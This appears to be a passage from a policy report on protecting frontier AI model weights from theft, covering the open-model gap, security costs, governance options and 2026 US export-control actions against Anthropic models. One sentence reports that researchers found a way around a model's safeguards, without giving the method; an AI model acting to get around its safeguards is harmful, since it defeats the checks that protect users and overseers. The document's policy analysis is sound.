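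Other estimates are longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* puts China's AI seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Some of these figures compare open models with closed ones and others compare countries, so they don't establish a trend.

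The gap between open and closed models may hardly matter for much ordinary work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that the open models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualized revenue. A foreign government that wants an assistant for its office workers therefore has little reason to steal a closed model.

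Stolen weights would still give a spy several things that an open model doesn't, the most valuable being access to a model the lab hasn't released. Rosen and Covino note that labs' internal models are often more capable than their public ones, and Raschka's comparison covers only public models. If a lab's best internal model were three months ahead of its best public one, stealing it would save a rival about six months instead of three. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* treats protecting these models as essential to the American lead.

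A thief might also want a particular ability, such as hacking, where Epoch AI's estimate suggests that a stolen model would save more time than in general work. Stealing the weights of a model that another government uses, unlike downloading a different model, would let a spy search for weaknesses without tripping the lab's monitoring and then exploit them against that government's copy.

Some of these advantages would not last. A stolen copy stays fixed while other models improve, so at the current gap a thief would need to steal a new public-grade model about every three months to stay ahead of open models. A state that kept its access to a lab would therefore gain much more than one that got in once.

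The gap also depends on security. US agencies allege that Moonshot improved Kimi K3 by distilling American models. If this is true, labs that protected their weights but kept selling model outputs to distillers would still have competitors close behind. Stopping distillation might widen the gap and make the weights more valuable to a thief.

Time could also become more valuable, because a three-month lead might produce far more progress at a lab close to automating AI research than it does now.

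Open models weaken the case for secrecy but not the case for guarding against sabotage. They also can't replace a model trained on an agency's secret files.

### What strict security might cost

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow even well-funded labs and help competitors in China that don't have to follow them. The 93-day gap allows a rough comparison between this lost progress and the benefit of preventing theft. If the rules slowed a lab by 10%, it would lose about 37 days of progress a year, so a theft that erased a 93-day lead would do as much damage as about two and a half years of the rules. At a 25% slowdown, the rules would have to prevent about one such theft a year to be worthwhile.

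This calculation counts only time, so it leaves out sabotage and the harm someone could do with a stolen model. It also assumes that the slowdown and the lead stay constant. Still, it suggests that a control that takes researchers a few hours a month needs much less justification than one that changes how the whole lab works.

Defense security can also make it harder for labs to hire foreign researchers. The think tanks CNAS (2025) and IFP (2025) recommended both stronger security for AI facilities and more effort to attract foreign researchers. The two goals are compatible if labs mainly restrict what people can do with the weights. But they conflict if the most important jobs require a clearance, as Arnold proposes, because formal clearances require US citizenship. A lab could reduce the conflict by giving only a few custodians direct access to the weights and letting everyone else work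 through restricted tools. This would not help under Arnold's plan for the riskiest models, which would keep the training methods secret too.

Strict secrecy could also keep out people who find problems. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue in a memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *Bold Emerging Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Policy for 2025 and Beyond* that AI companies already deter independent researchers from exposing flaws, and that this endangers national security. They want Congress to give good-faith researchers legal protection.

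Arnold, who has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy, still thinks transparency can't protect a lab from spies. That is true, but outsiders can test a model's behavior without having its weights. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that newer privacy technology lets outsiders examine AI systems without exposing companies' secrets. Classification would be much harder to reconcile with outside scrutiny. An evaluator might need a security clearance to ask about a training method, and an employee who answered without permission could face prosecution.

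Concentrated power is the hardest of these drawbacks to estimate. CSET wants the public to know who has access to AI abilities such as hacking and military strategy, which could help a few people gain power over everyone else. It also warns that excessive government secrecy could cause mistrust between countries. If the most capable models existed only at guarded sites, a small group of officials and executives would control them, and few others would know what they could do. Strict security would prevent a foreign government from abusing the models, but it might make abuse by the lab's own government easier.

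### Partial routes

A lab or government can adopt some defense practices without the rest.

| Route | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing only the weights | The model file | Training methods, data and the model's answers | Less convenient access for some researchers |
| A separate high-security site | The most capable models, once they are there | Models that the lab trains or runs elsewhere | Tens of billions of dollars at full scale |
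| Preparing now and switching on later | Little until the switch | Anything a spy takes first | Money and engineers' time |
| Government help | Whatever weaknesses the help uncovers and the lab fixes | Whatever the lab chooses not to fix | Government access to sensitive information about the lab |

Securing only the weights would disrupt research the least. But CSET warns that even developing the option to protect some weights from states could take years, because it is hard to secure a model while huge numbers of untrusted people are using it. Weights are therefore easiest to protect when the lab doesn't sell the model.

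Nevo proposes building a separate site in stages. The Defense or Energy Department would first build small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't pretrain new ones. These could serve government clients and, in an emergency, house a model whose importance became clear only after training. Rosen and Covino also recommend a small pilot to find out how well such security works and what it costs.

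Full-scale sites would follow the pilot. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does with the national laboratories. Starting with the pilot is better because it would replace some of today's guesses about cost with evidence.

Under a strategy Nevo calls "optionality", the government and labs would spend two or three years developing the tools for SL5 without necessarily using them all. Nevo argues that this doesn't in itself slow AI progress, which seems mostly right, although engineers who harden software can't spend the same hours on research.

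It is difficult to know when to switch to SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to turn it on within six months of deciding to. By Raschka's estimate of how far open models lag, they would match the best model public on the day of the decision about three months before the protection was ready. A lab would therefore have to decide before it had the model it most wanted to protect, and when its commercial reasons to wait were strongest.

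Government help could start soonest. Agencies can't always share intelligence without revealing their sources, but CSET points out that they can still share lessons from running secure facilities. Rosen and Covino want the NSA's AI Security Center to extend its voluntary partnerships to labs and data centers.

Nevo goes further and proposes that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. Labs would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Such exercises would be the most direct test of whether labs can withstand a state, and they would burden daily research less than clearances would. But the NSA also spies on foreign targets, and some of a lab's foreign customers might object to the agency knowing the lab's weaknesses in such detail.

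### RAND's four governance options

Mitch and colleagues studied what gets companies in other American industries to follow security rules, and used the lessons to develop four options for AI. They say they examined seven sets of rules, but their table lists eight, covering chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear reactors, classified contracts, other sensitive defense information, federal cloud services, health records and payment cards.

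The strictest option would need a new law. A new institute in the Commerce Department would sort developers into risk tiers by how much computing power they used for training. It would inspect labs in person, order government attacks to test their defenses, and fine companies or suspend their operations for serious violations.

The government could set security requirements only for developers that want to sell to federal agencies, and withdraw approval from those that fall short. Under industry-led certification, a consortium of labs would write the standards, hire outside auditors and publish a list of certified companies. Self-regulation would let each lab choose its own protections, with voluntary help from the government.

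| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting industry's burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government collaboration | Low | Low | High |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments and don't measure results at AI labs. The "high" rating for security under government-enforced standards is particularly uncertain because Mitch and colleagues leave the detailed controls for others to develop. The rating reflects how strict a regulator could be, and nobody has yet shown that a working lab could meet standards strict enough to stop a capable state.

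Regulation in other industries also shows how enforcement might be too weak. Regulators there seldom impose harsh penalties and usually give a company time to correct its mistakes. That makes sense for a hospital with poor password rules, but a lab whose weights were stolen during the grace period could not undo the theft.

Authorization for federal use has a different weakness because, as Mitch and colleagues point out, companies can give up classified work if the rules are too burdensome. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with labs were worth up to $200 million each, about 0.3% of the annualized revenue that Cloutier and colleagues attribute to Anthropic. Security rules that noticeably slowed a lab's commercial work could easily cost it more than such an agreement is worth.

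Mitch and colleagues think that strict, government-led rules may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that lighter options may be enough if the danger is more modest.

### Levers that governments have used or proposed

The US government took its strongest action so far on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that Amazon security researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury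 secretary about a day before the order.

Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them too.

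The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Fable 5 returned gradually and that the government cleared Mythos 5 for US organizations.

The order showed that the government could force a lab to withdraw its best products within hours. It restricted who could use the models but did not make the weights harder to steal. Its legal basis is also uncertain. Rasser notes that when a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so this use may not count as an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

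Export controls are even less useful for open models. Khawam observes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

The administration's other main tool is a formally voluntary framework for developers to work with agencies on security assessments. The June 2 executive order that set it up also ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government hasn't published the framework, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers. Tucker reported in August that lawmakers had already criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". In early October the White House launched a task force,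 the Super Intelligence Force, to look for new AI risks.

The Pentagon has also used its buying power to pressure a lab. When it labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department, Rasser writes. Threatening a lab's other customers puts much more pressure on it than canceling one contract. The dispute was over limits on military use, though, and a lab with excellent security could have received the same label.

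Rasser wants Congress to replace such improvised measures with an agency that reviews the security of frontier models. It would have legal power to impose proportionate emergency remedies and would be protected from capture by industry or politicians. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. The company and its critics in government may therefore agree that the state needs this power but disagree about how the state has behaved.

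*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a system closer to defense practice. Federal agencies would set hazard levels for models within six months, much as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities, and each level would require its own safeguards. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal staff do at weapons manufacturers, and would see problems that a yearly audit might miss. Labs and the government would have to vet the examiners carefully, because a foreign intelligence service could recruit them as well as employees.
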